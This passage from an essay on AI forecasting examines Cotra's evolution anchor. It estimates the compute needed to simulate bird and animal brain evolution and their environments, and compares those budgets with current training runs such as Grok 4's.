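In 2021 Corey Callaghan and colleagues estimated that there are about 50 billion wild birds, though some older estimates are several times higher. Olkowicz's counts range from about 130 million neurons in a zebra finch to 480 million in a starling. With 200 million neurons per bird, the total is 10¹⁹. The period runs from the split between crows and parrots, about 60 million years ago. At 1,000 FLOPS per neuron:

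10¹⁹ neurons × 1,000 FLOPS × 1.9 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP

This is about 16 million times less than the 3 × 10⁴⁴ for all animals on the same assumptions. The inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since nobody knows how many birds were alive 40 million years ago or how many neurons they had. But an error that large would shrink the seven-order-of-magnitude gap by only one order.

More seriously, the smaller budget leaves out the hundreds of millions of years over which earlier animals evolved the pallium that the first land birds already had. Engineers who started with those birds would need to know how to build such a brain. The budget also leaves out the birds' insect prey, their mammalian predators and the competitors that made quick learning worthwhile. If those animals had to behave realistically, the engineers would have to simulate some of their brains too.

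We also chose birds because we know that they succeeded. Someone at the start of the period would have had to choose which groups to simulate without knowing which would become intelligent. If ten groups had looked equally promising and only one was going to succeed, an engineer who tried them one at a time would have simulated five or six on average. Convergence limits this problem, because fewer attempts are wasted when more groups succeed. But the compute budget still covers only the evolution of intelligence at the level of crows and parrots.

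### The cost of a world to live in

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP includes only animals' nervous systems, not the environment they evolved in. Sempere argued that simulating the environment might take a great deal of computation too. As rough guides, he suggested the video game Minecraft and models of the Earth's atmosphere, which need hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹³ FLOPS respectively. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running them for a billion years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a negligible addition to Cotra's figure.

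That comparison understates the compute needed for the environment, because it assumes one copy of Minecraft for the whole planet. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own copy, the environment would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains. A compromise would be to use as much compute for the environment as for the brains. This would only double the total, and would provide one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. We can only guess whether such a world would be detailed enough.

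Estimates based on simulating every atom are much larger. Ahuja and Schmidt describe one of 10⁶⁰ FLOP, which they think is still too low because it allows only one operation per second for each atom.

Erdil tried to avoid the problem by treating the whole Earth as a computer. He started with the energy Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. He then reduced the estimate greatly, partly because living things are far less efficient than that minimum and most sunlight has no effect on evolution, and arrived at about 10⁴⁵ FLOP for a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These figures are close to Cotra's, but they limit how much computation took place on Earth, not how much would be needed to simulate an environment,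 since simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment would need to be realistic. They argue that nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve abstract reasoning, and that a well-designed test might judge an animal's ability in far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take. If they are right, even the estimate of the compute needed to simulate the brains is too high. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, thought that the environment could account for a significant part of the total compute but did not expect this to prevent anyone from building transformative AI.

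### Why engineers might need much less

Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Selection may even favour simpler brains in dangerous environments, where animals die before they can use what they learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Engineers could avoid most of this waste by selecting directly for intelligence, with tests that gradually get harder.

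Convergence supports this objection. If birds and mammals both evolved intelligence while selection acted mostly on other traits, a search aimed at intelligence should reach the same level with less computation, though convergence doesn't show how much less.

Modern AI training also searches differently from evolution. Evolution makes random changes to a genome, and its only feedback is how well the whole animal reproduces. Training by gradient descent measures how wrong a network's output is, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, and adjusts all the connections at once. A large network has billions of connections, so each adjustment uses far more information than one animal's reproductive success provides. Marius Hobbhahn proposed cutting the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% because evolution is such an inefficient search.

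But gradient descent only adjusts a network that people have already designed. Lin argued that evolution also searched through many ways of wiring a brain, including some that nobody yet knows how to describe, and that a fair estimate should include the computation for that search. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he expected progress to come from new methods that make old estimates irrelevant. Shulman replied that better algorithms have mostly followed increases in computing power. If so, researchers may find the necessary methods soon after they have enough computing power to test them.

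### Fifty seconds of evolution

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the largest known training run by July 2026 was for Grok 4, a language model from xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOPS for all animals together, this equals about 50 seconds of evolution. Companies don't always publish such figures, so there may have been larger runs, but a run ten times the size would still equal less than ten minutes.

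| Estimate | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Birds for 60 million years | 2 × 10³⁷ | 40 billion |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |
| All animals, at 1,000 FLOPS per neuron | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reported that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as outside researchers estimate, the site would need nearly 20 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe, to reach Cotra's anchor.

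The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the bird budget in about 15 years and 10⁴¹ FLOP in roughly 20. Growth probably can't stay that fast for that long. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from training for longer, and Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. The leading systems were on course to reach that limit around 2027. After that, growth would have to come from more or better chips.

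Yet AI systems have reached their present abilities with less compute than Cotra's anchor assigns to one minute of evolution. This comparison makes them look more efficient than they are, because they learn from human writing, which is itself a product of evolution and thousands of years of culture. An evolutionary simulation would have no such record. Even so, it is hard to believe that the remaining abilities would take hundreds of trillions of times as much compute. Current systems are good evidence that Cotra's anchor is far higher than most of the work of producing intelligence requires.

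### What a forecaster can still learn

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra's report turned estimates like these into dates by projecting how fast computing power and algorithms would improve, then calculating when they would reach the amount of compute that AGI might need. The writer Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that even the highest anchors would probably become affordable this century if progress continued at the rates Cotra estimated. A sceptic who rejected all the lower anchors would therefore still have to take the possibility of AGI this century seriously.

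That argument is weaker than it looked, because it assumes that growth will continue for decades and that neither luck nor the environment adds much to the compute required. An anchor six orders of magnitude too low would delay the date by about nine years if computing power kept growing fivefold a year, but by about 40 years at the slower rate that Shulman and Bostrom described.

Convergence doesn't change the size of the anchor much, but it makes treating the anchor as a limit more reasonable. In the earlier worked example, an engineer's credence in a relevant hard step fell from 40% to 25% because of the evidence from clever animals. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% weight on the evolution anchor, as Cotra did, and thinks the anchor is far too low if there is such a step. The share of the forecast at risk then falls from 4% to 2.5%, which would hardly move the expected date. Ahuja and Schmidt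 had already judged that Cotra's report mattered less than when it appeared, because forecasters could now extrapolate from the progress of actual AI systems.

The evidence matters more to someone who expects current methods to stall. That person might put half their credence on something like a rerun of evolution. The same change would reduce the part at risk from 20% to 12.5%.
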